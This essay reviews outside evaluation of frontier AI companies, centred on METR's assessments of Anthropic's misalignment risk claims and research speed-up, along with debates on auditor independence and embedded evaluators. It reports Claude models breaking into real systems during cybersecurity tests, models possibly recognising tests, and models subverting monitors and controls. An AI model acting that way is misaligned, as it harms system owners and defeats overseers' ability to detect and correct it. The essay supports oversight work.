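Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with this. A model could do serious damage inside the company long before its release, much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and controls, and the model may recognise the test. In September 2026, the heads of several leading companies promised to allow embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access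 like an employee's.

METR assessed two of Anthropic's claims that autumn. It worked from a single document for one assessment and spent eleven weeks inside the company for the other.

### Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment was low

In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. The newer rating of "low" comes from a 186-page document covering February to July 2026. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarises that document.

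Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument for that rating into eight claims. The right-hand column below gives the kind of evidence that would test each one.

| Anthropic's claim | What an outsider would need to test it |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | Tasks hard enough to show where those abilities end |
| The expected harm from known misalignment is low | Incident records and estimates of the worst outcomes |
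| Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | An alignment test with a known detection rate |
| The expected harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | The same, across many contexts |
| Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Trials of the monitoring and security controls |
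| Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unnoticed pervasive misalignment | Trials with a model that tries to evade the controls |
| Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong | Expert judgement |
| The risk from misalignment that someone built in deliberately is low | Security audits and tests for planted faults |

Anthropic supports the third claim with four arguments, about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to go wrong, the training of the current models, and its alignment assessment. It concludes from each argument that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and from all four together that it is "very unlikely".

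Combining the arguments works only if they are largely independent. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 1 and each argument divides them by three. Four independent arguments reduce the odds to 1 to 81, or a probability of about 1 per cent. If all four depend on the same alignment tests and so count as one, the odds are 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. The arguments probably overlap partly, since experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests would have found misalignment in those models.

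Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, which contains material missing from the public one, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. Its feedback led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

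### Why METR agreed

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training contributed less to their conclusion.

A misaligned model causes a catastrophe only if it can do enormous damage before anyone stops it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 30 per cent chance of being seriously misaligned and, if it is, a 0.1 per cent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. The risk is then 0.30 × 0.001, or 0.03 per cent. An assessor can call that low while knowing very little about the model's aims. If the second figure is 10 per cent for the next model, the risk rises to 3 per cent, even though the evidence about alignment is the same.

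So this conclusion won't hold for long, and the measurements behind it are getting weaker. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. These tasks tested research and programming more than covert action, so they are only indirect evidence about Anthropic's first claim. But if the tests of covert ability also become too easy for models, assessors will have to rely on the alignment evidence.

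Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic concedes, among other limitations, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that some misalignment may be harder to find than it expects.

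| Conclusion of the October review | Basis | Could a reader repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe was low | Judgement, mostly from limited capabilities | Partly, by following the public argument |
| Capabilities were limited | Anthropic's test results, plus judgement about what they imply | Partly, but few outsiders can test Mythos 5 |
| The document could not confidently rule out misalignment | Judgement about the argument | Largely, from the public version |
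| Monitoring was weaker than it appeared | Judgement from withheld examples | No |

METR took no new measurements for this review. A validated alignment test would have helped most with the third claim in Anthropic's list, because a known detection rate would have let the reviewers work out how much reassurance a clean result gives. Without that rate, they could only say that the result was not reassuring enough.

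### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments, which could make the next models arrive faster than anyone can make them safe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the size of this speedup, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

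METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement behind this uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, a year brings as much progress as about 23 months did before.

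That interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any speed-up, to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its scores the better guide. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how well benchmark scores reflect ability, which is a question of construct validity.

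METR also guesses that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. At 80 per cent, removing AI's contribution would leave Anthropic progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. Measuring AI's share would require something like an experiment in which some teams worked without AI, which a company racing its competitors has little reason to run.

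### What the redactions left out

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern in a study of what makes AI research faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

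METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. This makes the conclusions harder to trust without seeing the evidence, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

Access did let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but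 the two descriptions give readers quite different impressions.

| Conclusion of the November assessment | Basis | Could a reader repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores grew 1.9 times as fast | Measurement, sensitive to the choice of analysis | Only roughly, with published scores for released models |
| Progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast | Judgement combining the scores with other evidence | No, because Anthropic redacted much of that evidence |
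| AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration | Judgement | No |
| One indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 | Calculation from private figures | No |

The conclusion spread without most of these qualifications. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, and doesn't mention well-specified tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of 1.3 to 3, and says the assessment led many people to expect AI to advance sooner. These people changed their expectations without being able to examine the evidence.

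METR also used its access to review what Anthropic had said about this risk in August. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both conclusions are judgements. The blog post on the August document notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability were saturated, so the company had no good test to settle the matter either.

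### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An outside assessment can be correct without leading the developer to change anything. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for public evidence that companies had responded to outside evaluations. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, they classified 211 as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

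For 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and credited the finding. They found no such response in 154 cases (86 per cent). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

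The 86 per cent counted as having no response may include problems that companies fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator. If companies had silently dealt with half of those 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57 per cent instead of 14. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses. But outsiders cannot tell a silent repair from neglect, which is a failing in a system meant to let them check safety claims.

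Because few safety tests are validated, a company can also easily dismiss an unwelcome finding by saying that the test doesn't reflect real use. Sometimes the company will be right, and a response rate of 100 per cent would not be ideal if some findings came from bad tests.

A case at Anthropic shows that preparing for outside scrutiny can help a developer find problems it had missed. In July 2026, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff who were assembling transcripts to share with METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. METR hadn't found anything itself at that point. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and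 had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other incidents as severe.

In the other case, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey evidence was weak. METR then updated its review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. A better-argued report is a modest result, but it gives outsiders more to check.

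### Independence and payment

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68 per cent were internal. The same few outside organisations appear in different developers' system cards, and developers fund some of the organisations that evaluate them.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. But it still needs their cooperation. Of the 15 evaluations listed there, 12 were partnerships with developers, and the other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. An assessor that offends a company could lose its access, and then it could test only what the company sells to the public.

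Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and METR's staff are too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify METR.

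He wrote this in September 2026, before the two assessments. Both contain criticism that Anthropic presumably didn't want published, which counts against the idea that METR is too friendly with the company to criticise it. But the criticism doesn't resolve his point about authority. METR can call Anthropic's evidence inadequate, but it cannot delay a release.

Paid assessments can be as good as unpaid ones. Apollo Research charges market rates, but its fee never depends on the results, and it removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. However, a paying client can still choose another evaluator next time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore call for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and companies, and urgent work on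 other ways to pay auditors.

Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. More than 100 people, including staff of METR and SecureBio, signed a stricter list, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, protection from retaliation, direct contact with company boards, and the same access as senior employees who do comparable work. Companies could request redactions only within a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic could probably have justified its November redactions on those grounds, so these conditions would not have guaranteed that readers saw the missing evidence.

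Some secrecy is unavoidable, but assessors can at least disclose how it limited their work. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work there, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR used a similar right in November to tell readers that its findings depended on redacted material.

### Audits and embedded assessors

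Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which outside experts use non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on the company's statements. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors have more access and rely less on those statements. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

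Such an audit could still establish a good deal without validated benchmarks. For example, an auditor can check whether a filter is switched on without knowing how to measure misalignment. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier in a classifier (a model that filters dangerous requests or answers) related to chemical and biological weapons. Auditors can also check whether a company ran a test as described and whether it left out bad results.

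But the levels mainly rate how well auditors can trust the company, and an honest company may still have a test that doesn't work. Even at the highest level, an auditor who had ruled out deception by Anthropic could still miss deception by Claude. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to protect construct validity and to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. That is the right task, but auditors would have no better tests to do it with. Auditors will face the same problem where US states require audits by law.

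Apollo's approach starts from the claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify what developers say about safety, and Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make. They concern subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the systems that keep it or its successors under control:

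- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
- Monitoring would detect reasoning about it.

These claims are much easier to refute than to confirm. One genuine case of attempted subversion would refute the third claim, and assessors could recognise a clear case without a validated benchmark. Confirming "never" requires a search that would have found every case, and Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed a whole set. The second claim depends on valid tests. The fourth is more promising because assessors could plant examples of subversive reasoning and count how many the monitor catches, although planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones.

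Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI examining all four questions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends making such work continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter. It also recommends that assessors cover how the company monitors its internal AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and the models' alignment. Embedded assessors can test the monitoring and controls directly by attacking them, so for now they can probably contribute more there than on alignment.

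### Publishing more evidence or agreeing on standards

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verification is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR but writes in a personal capacity. Anthropic's list of claims supports her view. It includes the statement that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate a catastrophe, and it is hard to say what observation would refute that.

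She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming and testing their own hypotheses about risk and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but would no longer have to accept their interpretation.

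Of the proposals, this one depends least on validated benchmarks. It would also help people build them, because researchers need published incidents and transcripts to check whether a test predicts real behaviour. Its weakness is that companies control the evidence. METR shares Cotra's aims, but in November it could not publish most of the evidence that had persuaded it. Transparency may work better for incidents than for research methods, because details of incidents mainly embarrass the company, while details of methods help its competitors.

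Apollo and Cotra disagree less than it first appears. Apollo's four claims are more precise than "the risk is low", and trying to refute one would produce the kind of evidence Cotra wants. The two differ mainly on whether assessors should decide what to examine based on the developer's claims. Assessors who do so may miss a danger that the developer never mentioned.

The Brookings Institution, a think tank, argues that access is not evidence. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, similarly says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The November assessment supports both points, since METR had excellent access and still could not narrow its estimate beyond a range of 1.3 to 3. But this is not a reason to delay access until better tests exist, because outsiders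 would never have seen the withheld monitoring examples without it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes an industry standards body. Without validated benchmarks, such a body could not set a meaningful pass mark for alignment, but it could require companies to report incidents in the same format and to state how often their monitors miss planted attacks. It could also pay for validation studies, which no single developer has much reason to fund. The risk is that companies would write lenient rules for themselves. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors supervised by a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, the US body that oversees accounting firms' audits of public companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Either body could do harm by adopting a benchmark too early, since every developer would then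 train towards the same unvalidated test.
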